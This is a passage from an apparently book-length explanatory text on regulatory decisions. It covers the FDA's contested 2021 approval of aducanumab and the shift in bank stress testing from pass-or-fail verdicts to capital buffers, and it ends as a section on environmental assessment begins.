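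| Trial and dose | Difference from placebo (CDR-SB points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE, high | −0.39 | −0.69 to −0.09 | 0.012 |
| EMERGE, low | −0.26 | about −0.56 to +0.04 | 0.090 |
| ENGAGE, high | +0.03 | −0.26 to +0.33 | 0.833 |
| ENGAGE, low | −0.18 | about −0.47 to +0.11 | about 0.2 |

In EMERGE, patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points over the 18 months and patients on the high dose by 1.35. The difference of 0.39 is less than the smallest change a clinician can record, half a point in one area, such as from no memory loss to very mild memory loss. If decline is steady, patients on the high dose took 18 months to reach the state that patients on placebo reached in about 14, a delay of about four months, with a confidence interval of one to seven months.

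The FDA's clinical reviewers considered the effect large enough to matter. They regarded any change on the CDR-SB as meaningful, and they stressed a separate measure of daily activities, on which high-dose patients in EMERGE declined 40% less than those on placebo, a difference of 1.7 points on a 53-point scale.

Averaging the high-dose results of the two trials gives a benefit of 0.18 points, or about two months, with an interval from −0.39 to +0.03, where negative values favor the drug. The p-value is about 0.09, which misses the usual threshold. Two trials of the same drug would differ by as much as these did about one time in twenty by chance. It is quite possible that ENGAGE and EMERGE differed only by chance and that the drug has a small effect or none.

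The harms were much clearer than the benefits. Scans showed brain swelling in 35% of high-dose patients in EMERGE and 36% in ENGAGE, and in 65% of those with two copies of the gene variant. Small bleeds appeared in about a fifth of the high-dose patients who had swelling, compared with 9% of those without it in EMERGE and 6% in ENGAGE. Most people with these abnormalities had no symptoms, and nearly all the swelling cleared up. About 1.5% of high-dose patients had a serious event, such as a seizure or delirium, compared with 0.2% on placebo.

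### What the FDA asked its advisers

Biogen took the new data to the FDA in the spring of 2019, and that June the two agreed to analyse them together. They began by modelling how the trials would have ended, which they called virtual completion. Biogen finished its application in July 2020, and the FDA convened its advisory committee on 6 November.

The committee voted on four questions. The quotations come from the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020), and the vote counts come from BioSpace (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*. Study 103 was a small early trial that Biogen designed mainly to test safety.

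| What the FDA asked | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301", amount to "strong evidence that supports the effectiveness of aducanumab"? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does the early trial "provide supportive evidence of the effectiveness of aducanumab"? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen shown "strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect on Alzheimer's disease pathophysiology"? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
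| Given "the understanding provided by the exploratory analyses" and the other results, is it "reasonable to consider Study 302 as primary evidence of effectiveness"? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA asked members to judge EMERGE "without regard for Study 301", which was ENGAGE. A member who did so could reasonably have voted yes, because EMERGE had met its main goal. Eight voted no, and Dickson and colleagues found that four of them had specifically objected that nobody could ignore ENGAGE. The no votes therefore include objections to the question as well as answers to it.

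The final question included ENGAGE again, but only alongside analyses meant to explain its failure. Members never voted on whether the two trials together showed a benefit, or whether that benefit outweighed the swelling and bleeding. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020) reports that members accused the agency of bias in how it presented the analyses.

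The FDA got its most favorable answer on the drug's biological effect, which includes removing amyloid. It did not ask whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients. Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's neuroscience office, told the meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

### The FDA's reviewers disagree

The FDA's clinical reviewers found EMERGE "exceptionally persuasive" on several measures and thought that ENGAGE did not meaningfully detract from it. The agency's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, thought ENGAGE directly contradicted EMERGE and wanted another study. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* quotes him telling the committee that there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing".

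Dickson and colleagues, who had written to the FDA and the committee about the drug, went through the dispute point by point and mostly sided with the clinical reviewers. They correctly rejected the statisticians' technical argument that the high dose's good results on three other scales no longer counted once the low dose had failed on the main outcome. The trial plan, which the FDA had accepted in 2015, expressly allowed testing of the high dose to continue.

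Massie also worried that patients with swelling might guess that they were on the drug, which could bias their interviews. When analysts dropped all data collected after a patient's scan showed swelling or bleeding, the benefit in EMERGE grew from 0.39 to 0.57 points. If wishful answers from those patients had inflated the benefit, it would have shrunk, although the 0.57 is less precise because it is based on fewer patients.

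The clinical reviewers' explanation for why ENGAGE had failed was weaker. They blamed insufficient dosing and a few high-dose patients who had declined unusually fast. If insufficient dosing were the reason, patients who received more of the drug should have declined more slowly. But the statisticians pointed out that, among EMERGE patients treated after the dose change, the low dose had done better than the high dose. Non-carriers, who had received the full dose all along, generally benefited less than carriers. Excluding the fast decliners reduces the gap between the trials only from 0.42 points to 0.33. Even Dickson and colleagues think that the known explanations account for less than half of the gap, and they conclude that ENGAGE has to count as evidence against the drug.

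They combine all four scales across both trials, which gives 20% less decline and a p-value of 0.0003. The result depends on which scales are included, since the combined p-value for the CDR-SB alone was about 0.09. The p-value of 0.0003 also assumes that the scales overlap only slightly, at the bottom of the range the paper reports, and more overlap would raise it.

### From slowing decline to lowering amyloid

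In March and April 2021 the neuroscience office took the case to a council of senior FDA officials. Most members thought that the application fell short of substantial evidence, and most recommended a third trial, according to minutes in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. One member argued that wrongly approving the drug would be worse than wrongly rejecting it, because millions of people might take a drug that did nothing for them or harmed them. A senior leader answered that patients with an irreversible disease were willing to accept some uncertainty, and suggested accelerated approval. The council did not pursue the idea because nobody had presented it as an option.

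Under accelerated approval, the faster route for serious diseases, the company has to show that its drug affects a proxy measure, which stands in for the outcome the decision is about, rather than that patients do better. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company then has to run a further trial to confirm that benefit. Neither the FDA nor federal law defines "reasonably likely", according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025), so officials have to decide case by case where the threshold lies.

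Senior officials met on 26 April to decide, and most supported accelerated approval. Sylva Collins, who headed the biostatistics office, argued that the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval*. Two days later, and three weeks after the council's last meeting, the FDA told Biogen about the new route. It approved the drug on 7 June without going back to the advisory committee.

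For nine months the FDA had been asking whether aducanumab slows decline. It now asked whether the drug lowers amyloid, and whether lowering amyloid is reasonably likely to help. ENGAGE had been the main evidence against approval, but it now supported approval because high-dose patients in both trials had lost a great deal of amyloid, with p-values below 0.0001.

In *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021), a memo to the committee's chair, Dunn explained that accelerated approval exists for promising drugs whose benefit is still uncertain, and that the conflict between the trials had left such uncertainty. This is a fair description of the law, but a regulator usually relies on a proxy because nobody has yet measured the outcome itself. Two large trials of aducanumab had already measured it, and one had found no benefit.

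### Amyloid as a proxy measure

Amyloid plaques are one of the two defining signs of Alzheimer's disease, and aducanumab clearly removes them. After 78 weeks, 48% of high-dose patients in EMERGE and 31% in ENGAGE had fallen below a proposed cut-off for counting as amyloid-positive. Across nine treatment groups in three trials, the groups that lost more amyloid tended to decline more slowly. Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* reports that the FDA also cited early trials of two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab. Earlier antibodies had not helped patients, but they had not removed plaque either, so their failures were weak evidence about the effect of removing it.

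The exception among the nine groups was the high-dose group in ENGAGE. Its amyloid reduction was only about a sixth smaller than that of the high-dose group in EMERGE. If benefit were proportional to amyloid removal, the ENGAGE patients should have gained about 0.33 points, but the upper end of that trial's interval is 0.26. This counts somewhat against the theory but does not refute it, because the EMERGE figure is uncertain too.

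The statisticians added that individual patients who lost more amyloid in EMERGE hardly did better than those who lost less. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists replied that such comparisons can mislead even when a marker works well for whole groups. In its own 2018 guidance, the FDA had also found "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on such markers would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and it had not revised that guidance when it approved the drug.

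Later trials have strengthened the case for amyloid. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* gives lecanemab's main result as a benefit of 0.45 points on the CDR-SB, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.67. This is close to the EMERGE result but more precise, and it makes that result easier to believe. In 2022, however, another amyloid antibody, gantenerumab, failed to slow decline in two trials. If a drug has to clear enough plaque to work, as supporters of the theory can argue, then the useful proxy is the amount removed, and someone has to decide how much is enough. The lecanemab result also came too late to justify aducanumab's approval in June 2021. Lecanemab had to show a benefit in its own trial, which is what most of the FDA's council had wanted from aducanumab.

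### What the investigators found

The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year to July 2020. No official record existed for 66 of them. The House committees also objected to the FDA and Biogen jointly writing the briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA had previously written joint documents only for cancer drugs, and its cancer office said it would have hesitated to use one when its reviewers disagreed. The statisticians saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due. At one point the FDA asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's part of the text.

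An internal FDA review had already concluded that the joint document was inappropriate in this case and that it leaned towards approval. The review found the early contacts with Biogen proper, given the need for treatments. Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022) reports that the agency defended its officials' conduct and said it had begun carrying out the recommendations.

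The inspector general of the US health department then examined 24 accelerated approvals to see whether aducanumab was an isolated case. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identifies problems with three, including aducanumab. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers, and for two it had relied on analyses that were not in the company's original plan. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council must advise on an application. The FDA refused, and the inspector general closed the recommendation unimplemented in May 2026. Congress had tightened the law in 2022. AJMC (2025) describes a new requirement that the confirmatory trial begin before the FDA grants accelerated approval.

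### What "approved" left out

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on the basis of brain scans. One of the two trials had found no benefit, the agency's head of biostatistics had opposed approval, and Biogen had until August 2029 to finish the trial that would settle whether the drug worked. A doctor or patient who heard only that the drug was approved could not have known any of this. The label made the problem worse by covering Alzheimer's disease at any stage, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. The FDA narrowed it a month later.

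Several other decision makers judged the evidence for themselves rather than relying on the approval. The Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai declined to give the drug, and the Department of Veterans Affairs left it off its list of medicines. *Conventional Versus New Treatment* records that the European Medicines Agency rejected the drug in December 2021, and Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022.

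Biogen expected Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, to cover more than 85% of the patients, so Medicare's coverage decision mattered most. The drug cost $56,000 a year at launch and $28,200 after Biogen cut the price. In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay only for patients in approved studies, which in effect made proof of benefit a condition of payment again. Within weeks, Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation.

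In 2024 Biogen gave up its licence and closed the confirmatory trial early. About 1,000 patients had enrolled by then, according to Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?*, and critics were calling on the company to publish their data.

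## Bank stress tests and the move away from pass or fail

A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe hypothetical recession designed by its supervisors. Capital is the shareholders' money in the bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. Supervisors use the estimate to decide whether a bank may pay dividends and buy back shares, or must keep its capital and perhaps raise more. If they wrongly allow these payouts, a weak bank can pay out money it will need. Wrongly blocking them makes a sound bank fund itself with more capital than it needs, which can make its loans more expensive.

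Banks either passed or failed the early stress tests. European supervisors have since dropped the pass mark, and the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, now uses each bank's result to set a capital requirement for that bank.

### From an invented recession to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve tests the largest US banks every year and most others with at least $100 billion in assets every two years. It starts by writing a scenario. The Federal Reserve (2026) published the 2026 scenario in February and noted that it was not a forecast. In it, unemployment rises by about 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, and commercial property prices fall by 39%. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock and the default of their largest trading partner.

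Each bank sends the Fed data on its loans, securities and income. The Fed's models then project losses and income over nine quarters, assuming the bank stays about the same size. The projected losses depend heavily on what the bank owns. *2026 Federal Reserve Stress Test Results* (Federal Reserve, 2026) reports projected losses of 1.5% on ordinary US mortgages and 17.1% on credit card balances.

The models convert these projections into a capital ratio, which is the bank's common equity divided by its risk-weighted assets. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) explains that the weights reflect how risky regulators consider each type of asset. Most corporate loans count in full, most mortgages count at half their value, and US government bonds are not counted. The lowest ratio in the nine quarters is the main result, and the legal minimum is 4.5%.

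Citigroup entered the 2026 test with a ratio of 13.2%, or $13.20 of capital for every $100 of risk-weighted assets. The models projected $62.3 billion of income after running costs and about $61 billion of losses, including $51 billion from loans. The bank therefore roughly broke even over the period and finished back at 13.2%. But the losses came before much of the income, so the ratio fell to 10.3% before recovering. That low was 5.8 points above the minimum, and under a pass-or-fail rule the result would have no further consequences for the bank.

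Under the present rule, the Fed uses the fall to set a stress capital buffer, which the bank has to hold on top of the minimum. The formula is

buffer = the larger of (fall in the ratio + one year of planned dividends) and 2.5%

Citigroup's ratio fell 2.9 points in the stress test. If its planned dividends came to 0.4% of risk-weighted assets, an invented but plausible figure, its buffer would be 3.3%. The largest banks also carry a surcharge because their failure would do so much damage, and Citigroup's was 3.5% in 2025. Its total requirement would then be 4.5 + 3.3 + 3.5 = 11.3%. Its actual ratio was 13.2%, or 1.9 points higher.

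### The American test of 2009

The Fed and other US regulators ran the first big public stress test in the spring of 2009, when investors did not know which banks were solvent. It covered the 19 largest US bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program: Overview of Results* (Federal Reserve, 2009) projected losses of about $600 billion over two years in the harsher of two scenarios. The projected loss rate on loans was 9.1%, higher than banks had suffered in the 1930s.

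Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, $75 billion in all, of which Bank of America needed about $34 billion. The regulators published each bank's shortfall and its projected losses on each kind of loan. A reader who thought the regulators were too optimistic about credit card losses could recalculate the shortfall with a higher loss rate.

The US Treasury had promised in advance to supply whatever capital a bank could not raise from investors within six months. Nine of the ten banks managed without it. The tenth, a car-finance company called GMAC (now Ally), took more public money.

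Many commentators thought the scenario too mild because unemployment was already close to the 8.9% it assumed for 2009. Unemployment averaged 9.3% that year, but in 2010 it averaged 9.6%, below the 10.3% in the scenario. The recession in the scenario was therefore about as bad as the real one, and the test was useful even though it wasn't especially severe.

### Europe in 2010 and 2011

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks in July 2010. Seven fell short of the pass mark, by a total of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland agreed a rescue loan of €85 billion with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, and set aside up to €35 billion of it for its banks.

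Part of the problem was how the test treated government debt. It applied losses to government bonds that banks held for trading but not to those they planned to keep until repayment, and most of the bonds were in the second group. Investors were worried that a government would default, but governments were unwilling to publish a scenario in which one did.

A new body, the European Banking Authority, ran the next test in 2011. It set the pass mark at 5% on a stricter measure of capital and released thousands of figures on each bank, including its holdings of each country's bonds. Eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender, passed with a projected ratio of 10.4%. That October it ran out of funding, and Belgium bought its Belgian arm for €4 billion while three governments prepared to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

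Dexia had relied on short-term loans to pay for long-term assets, and lenders stopped renewing the loans. Its capital ratio was more than twice what it needed to pass the stress test, but that did not prevent the run. The test measured whether a bank's capital could absorb losses, but not whether the bank could keep borrowing.

In December 2011 the authority asked banks for a 9% capital ratio after valuing their government bonds at market prices, and this time it found a shortfall of about €115 billion. Some of the increase came from the higher threshold and some from the worsening crisis, so the increase does not measure how wrong the July test was. Still, the shortfall grew a lot in five months, mainly because of decisions about what to count and where to set the threshold.

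### Why investors believed one test and not the other

Economists have looked for the answer in share prices, usually through event studies, which compare how a bank's shares move when results appear with how they would normally move given the rest of the market. Candelon and Sy (2015), in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, compared the US and European tests of 2009 to 2013. The 2009 test raised the tested banks' share prices substantially on average. The European test of 2011 was the only one with a negative effect.

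Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, found that before the 2009 results came out, investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares fell at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected, so investors learned more from the size of a shortfall than from the verdict. Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as Information Producers*, found that the 2011 European results also contained information investors had not anticipated. Investors seem to have used the detailed figures even though they did not believe the overall verdict.

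These studies measure whether investors learned something new from the results, not whether the results were accurate. They also cannot easily separate the effect of the test from that of the Treasury's promise. A bank's shares might have risen in May 2009 because investors believed the loss estimates, or because they now knew that the government would supply capital if the estimates proved too low.

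I think the promise mattered a great deal, partly because it made it safer for supervisors to be honest. A supervisor that announces a shortfall with no money to fill it may start the bank run it fears, so it has a reason to find only small shortfalls. The US government could easily cover $75 billion. In Europe, each government backed its own banks, and several of those governments were in financial trouble themselves. National supervisors, who had the most to lose from a bad result, also did much of the work, using the banks' own models.

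Ireland's experience in 2011 supports this explanation. Its central bank ran a new test that March, when the rescue money was available, and an outside firm, BlackRock, estimated the loan losses. The central bank found that four banks needed €24 billion, including more than €18 billion for the two that had passed the European test eight months earlier.

### How Europe dropped its pass mark

In 2014, before taking over supervision of the euro area's largest banks, the European Central Bank had auditors check the value of their loans. It then tested the banks against a pass mark, a capital ratio of 5.5% in an adverse scenario. Twenty-five of 130 banks fell short, by about €25 billion in total, though about half of them had already raised enough capital to cover their shortfalls.

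The European Banking Authority set no pass mark for its 2016 test of 51 banks. It said earlier tests were meant to find banks that needed capital immediately, while the new one would help supervisors decide how much capital each bank should hold. Banks already had different requirements, so a single pass mark would have been too strict for some and too lenient for others. Supervisors now use the projected fall in capital as a starting point for "guidance", an amount they expect a bank to hold above its binding requirement. If a bank drops below the guidance, supervisors watch it more closely but do not automatically limit its dividends.

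The 2016 results still exposed the weakest bank without a pass mark. They showed the capital ratio of Monte dei Paschi di Siena, an Italian bank, falling to about −2%, and an official verdict would have added little. The bank announced a plan to raise €5 billion on the same day, but it failed to find the investors and received €5.4 billion from the Italian state in 2017. The test correctly identified the problem, but supervisors still had to decide when to act and who would pay.

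Without a pass mark, outsiders find it harder to check a supervisor's decision about an ordinary bank. They can see the projected ratio, but supervisors use judgement to get from that ratio to the guidance, and in 2016 they did not publish individual banks' guidance.

### The Fed replaces its verdict with a buffer

From 2011 the Fed used its annual test to approve or reject each large bank's plan for dividends and share buybacks. It could object if the bank's projected capital ratio fell below a minimum. It could also object on qualitative grounds, whatever the ratio, if it found the bank's methods for measuring risk and planning its capital too weak. Citigroup's projected ratios met the minimums in 2014, but the Fed rejected its plan because the bank could not reliably project losses across its global business.

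A bank about to fail the quantitative part of the test could cut its planned payouts and try again, so quantitative failures became rare. The Fed also found the pass-or-fail verdict awkward to enforce. In 2018 it gave Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley a conditional pass and held their payouts near recent levels instead of rejecting their plans.

The Fed ended the qualitative objection for most banks in 2019. It said that the banks' planning had improved greatly and examiners could deal with remaining weaknesses through ordinary supervision during the year. Banks had also complained that they could not tell what standard they had to meet. But the public objection had been useful because it embarrassed a bank's directors in a way that a confidential letter from an examiner does not.

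The stress capital buffer, which followed in 2020, removed the sudden change in consequences at the 4.5% pass mark. Suppose two banks start with capital ratios of 13%, and the test reduces one to 4.6% and the other to 4.4%. Under the old rule, the first could go ahead with its plan and the second could not, though the difference between them was far smaller than the likely error in the models. Under the new rule, leaving dividends aside, each bank has to hold 4.5% plus the amount its ratio fell in the test, which is 12.9% for the first bank and 13.1% for the second.

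The penalties are also gradual. A bank that dips slightly into its buffer may still pay out up to 60% of its recent earnings, and the limit falls in steps to zero as the bank uses more of the buffer. According to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* (2025), executives' bonuses also face limits.

In the 2026 results, all five banks in the table stayed above the minimum, so a simple pass would have hidden how much they differed. The last column gives each bank's buffer under the formula, assuming no dividends.

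| Bank | Starting ratio | Lowest ratio | Fall in points | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Schwab | 30.4% | 32.2% | none | 2.5% |
| PNC | 10.6% | 10.3% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| Citigroup | 13.2% | 10.3% | 2.9 | 2.9% |
| First Citizens | 11.2% | 6.7% | 4.5 | 4.5% |
| Deutsche Bank's US unit | 22.6% | 14.4% | 8.2 | 8.2% |

PNC's and Citigroup's capital ratios fell to the same low point, so both banks would have passed a pass-or-fail test by the same margin. But Citigroup's ratio fell nearly ten times as far, and only the buffer reflects that. Deutsche Bank's US unit still had plenty of capital at its low point, but it gets the largest buffer because its safety depends on continuing to hold that much.

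The 2.5% floor brings back some of the coarseness of pass or fail. The projected fall was below 2.5 points at 20 of the 32 banks, so many of them would have the same buffer despite different results. For example, Charles Schwab, whose ratio never dropped below its starting point, would get the same buffer as PNC.

### Model error and yearly swings

Each buffer looks precise but comes from one run of one set of models. The 2026 test projected about $708 billion of losses, but the combined capital ratio was projected to fall only from 12.8% to 11.2% because the models also projected $719 billion of income after running costs. If that income were 10% lower, the banks would have $72 billion less before tax by the end of the nine quarters. That is about 0.6% of their risk-weighted assets, compared with a total projected fall of 1.6 points. The results give no range around the projected fall.

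Changing the models also changes the results. *DFAST model changes would boost capital ratios* (DFAST is the test's official abbreviation), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports the Fed's calculation that its proposed revisions would have raised banks' stressed ratios by 0.29 points on average over the previous two years, with no change in the banks themselves. After Morgan Stanley asked the Fed to reconsider its 2025 result, the Fed cut the bank's buffer from 5.1% to 4.3%.

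Requirements can therefore change widely from one year to the next. Goldman Sachs had to hold capital equal to 13.7% of its risk-weighted assets in 2024 and 10.9% in 2025, American Banker reports. For a bank with $700 billion of risk-weighted assets, the difference is almost $20 billion. The requirement for Deutsche Bank's US unit went from 13.8% in 2023 to 18.4% and then to 16%. Some of this reflects changes in what banks own, but each year's new scenario also affects banks differently.

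The size of the combined fall has also changed. It was between 2.1 and 2.8 points in every test from 2020 to 2024, then 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. According to the Fed's breakdown of the latest change, higher loan losses and smaller gains on bonds each added about 0.2 points to the fall. Higher projected interest income reduced it by about 0.5, partly because banks had recently earned more and partly because interest rates fell less in the new scenario. Projected loan losses rose even though the total fall shrank, so a reader who saw only the total might wrongly conclude that banks had made safer loans.

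### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, a risk that the Fed's main scenario left out. The bank had taken in large deposits when rates were near zero and put much of the money into long-term bonds. A bond that pays a low fixed rate loses value when new bonds pay more. As a rough guide, a bond portfolio with an average life of six years loses 6% of its value for every percentage point that rates rise.

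By the end of 2022 the bank had an unrealized loss of about $15 billion on $91 billion of bonds that it planned to keep until repayment, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let it leave the loss out of its profits and capital as long as it did not sell the bonds, so it reported a healthy capital ratio of 12%. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

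The Fed never put Silicon Valley Bank through its stress test. Congress raised the size threshold for annual testing in 2018, and the Fed's 2019 rules called for testing banks of its size every two years and gave them time to prepare. The bank grew past $100 billion in assets in 2021, and its first test would have come in 2024.

An earlier test would probably not have caught the problem. In the Fed's main scenarios of 2022 and 2023, long-term interest rates fell, as they do in most recessions, so the bank's bonds would have gained value on paper. The test also did not model a run by depositors.

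This gap remains in the binding test. In the 2026 scenario, the ten-year interest rate falls by 1.8 points. The resulting bond gains and similar items add $42.6 billion to the tested banks' capital. The Levy Economics Institute argues that the test therefore counts the income banks earn from high rates but misses most of the losses those rates cause. It would like the test to include a recession in which inflation keeps rates high while unemployment rises. Only 9 of the 32 banks are in the two size categories whose capital has to reflect changes in the value of bonds available for sale. None has to count losses on bonds it plans to keep.

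The Fed did try other scenarios in 2024, including one with rising rates and a sudden increase in what banks pay for deposits. It published those results only for the banks as a group and did not use them to set requirements. In October 2025 Michael Barr, a Fed governor who led the Fed's bank supervision when Silicon Valley Bank failed, said the rules on interest-rate risk still needed more work (Xiao, 2025, *Interest rate risk rules need more work, says Fed's Barr*).

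Examiners had noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed. The Fed's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) counted 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Examiners had found weak risk management, which a capital ratio does not measure, but had not forced the bank to fix it in time. This weakens the argument that ordinary supervision could replace the qualitative objection.

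### Should banks see the models?

For years the Fed described its models only in general terms. From 2019 it released more detail, which the Federal Reserve (2019) said would improve public understanding while preserving its ability to test banks independently. In December 2024 it promised to seek public comment on major changes to the test. The Federal Reserve's *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework of administrative law* (2024) attributes the decision to legal changes, as courts had become less willing to defer to regulators. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reports that banking groups sued soon afterwards, arguing that the Fed should have sought comment on its scenarios. The plaintiffs included the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add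 transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025).

The first argument for publishing the models is fairness. The test sets a legal requirement worth billions of dollars to a single bank, and a bank cannot show that a model is wrong without seeing it. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that regulators should not set capital requirements in a way "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny", as quoted in RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025). A statement of support published by the Federal Reserve (2025) adds that public feedback would help the Fed improve its models and scenarios. Morgan Stanley's successful appeal is some evidence that the tests contain errors.

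Opponents reply that banks will choose assets that do well on the test. Suppose the published model expects to lose 6% of one kind of corporate loan and 10% of another, when in a real recession both would lose 10%. A bank that moves $50 billion from the second kind to the first cuts its projected losses by $2 billion. If it has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, its capital requirement drops by about 0.4 percentage points, but the bank is no safer. Other banks can read the same model and make the same move, so a mistake by the Fed can expose the whole system to the same risk.

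Banks could do something similar with the scenario. *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* records the warning that early publication lets banks rearrange their balance sheets to reduce their projected losses. The Fed's October 2025 proposal would make this harder by moving the date of the tested balance sheet from 31 December to 30 September. The proposed scenarios come out by 15 October, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, so banks would see them too late to change the balance sheet tested that year. Banks could still adapt to the models, which change much less from year to year.

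In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank was breaching its internal risk limits, according to its own interest-rate model. The Fed's review found that managers changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay, which lowered the measured risk without any change in the bank's bond holdings.

Barr's main objection is that the tests will stagnate if the Fed has to invite and answer comments before changing a model. The best evidence for this comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee American mortgages. From 2002, their regulator set part of their capital requirement with a stress test whose workings it had published in full as a formal rule. They kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator badly underestimated losses,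 both because it never updated the mortgage model while the rule was in force and because its scenario for house prices was not severe enough.

A secret model can also be out of date, and outsiders would have no way to tell. The Fannie and Freddie case is a stronger argument against rules that are slow to change than against publishing them. The Fed could publish its models and still revise them quickly, but the banks sued largely to stop it from changing them without letting the banks comment.

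### The frozen buffers and the final rules

The delay Barr had warned of came almost immediately. The models were out for comment during the 2026 test, so the Fed kept them largely unchanged. In February 2026 it also voted to keep every bank's existing buffer until 2027. Bowman said that waiting would let the Fed correct any deficiencies in the models first. Barr dissented because the freeze left buffers at "outdated levels" when a new test could have updated them (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*).

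The Fed therefore tested 32 banks in June 2026 and attached no consequence to the results. It had replaced the pass-or-fail verdict with a capital buffer six years earlier, but in 2026 the results served only as a verdict. The Federal Reserve (2026) said that the test "confirmed that large banks are well positioned to weather a severe recession", and the headline of Campbell (2026), *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, used the language of an exam.

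The Federal Reserve (2026) made the changes final on 30 September 2026. The vote was 6 to 1, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the changes. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. This reduces reliance on a single scenario, but only for trading losses.

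From 2028, the Fed will also base each bank's capital buffer on the average of its two latest stress test results. It is waiting until then so that both tests will have used models open to public comment. The Fed expects averaging and the other changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level of capital.

Averaging each year's result with the previous year's could produce a figure like that. If a bank's results in three successive years are X₁, X₂ and X₃, its averaged result moves from (X₁ + X₂)/2 to (X₂ + X₃)/2, a change of (X₃ − X₁)/2. When the results vary at random around a steady level, X₃ typically differs from X₁ by about as much as from X₂, so averaging halves the typical year-to-year change.

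When a bank's risk changes, averaging delays the response. If its projected fall jumps from 2 points to 6 because it has become riskier, the average in the first year is 4. The Levy Economics Institute expects this delay to matter most when the tests begin to reflect the cost of high interest rates. Recent results have been improving, so for now averaging would make most banks' measured falls larger. Risk.net's *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks* found that this would have happened to 16 of the 22 banks tested in both 2025 and 2026.

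Barr cast the only vote against the final rules, warning that they would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience. He has argued for higher minimum requirements and a non-binding test, with supervisors dealing with risks particular to one bank. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, has a similar view and told reporters that the Fed should use stress tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. If the results did not set legal requirements, the Fed could try several scenarios a year, including one with rising rates, and change its models as it learned more. But supervisors would then have to act on what they found, and at Silicon Valley Bank they had 31 findings and did not act in time.

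## Environmental assessment and the finding of no significant impact

An environmental assessment predicts what a mine, road, pipeline or dam would do to its surroundings, so that officials can consider the harm before they decide whether to allow the project. The practice spread around the world from the United States, where the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) became law in 1970. Assessors report on effects on river water, nesting birds and burial grounds, which can't be measured in a common unit. They usually classify each effect as "significant" or "not significant".

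In the United States, whether a project's environmental impact is judged significant determines how much study the project gets. Under a 2012 Canadian law, that judgment determined whether the cabinet had to decide if the project was worth the harm.

### What "significant" decides in the United States

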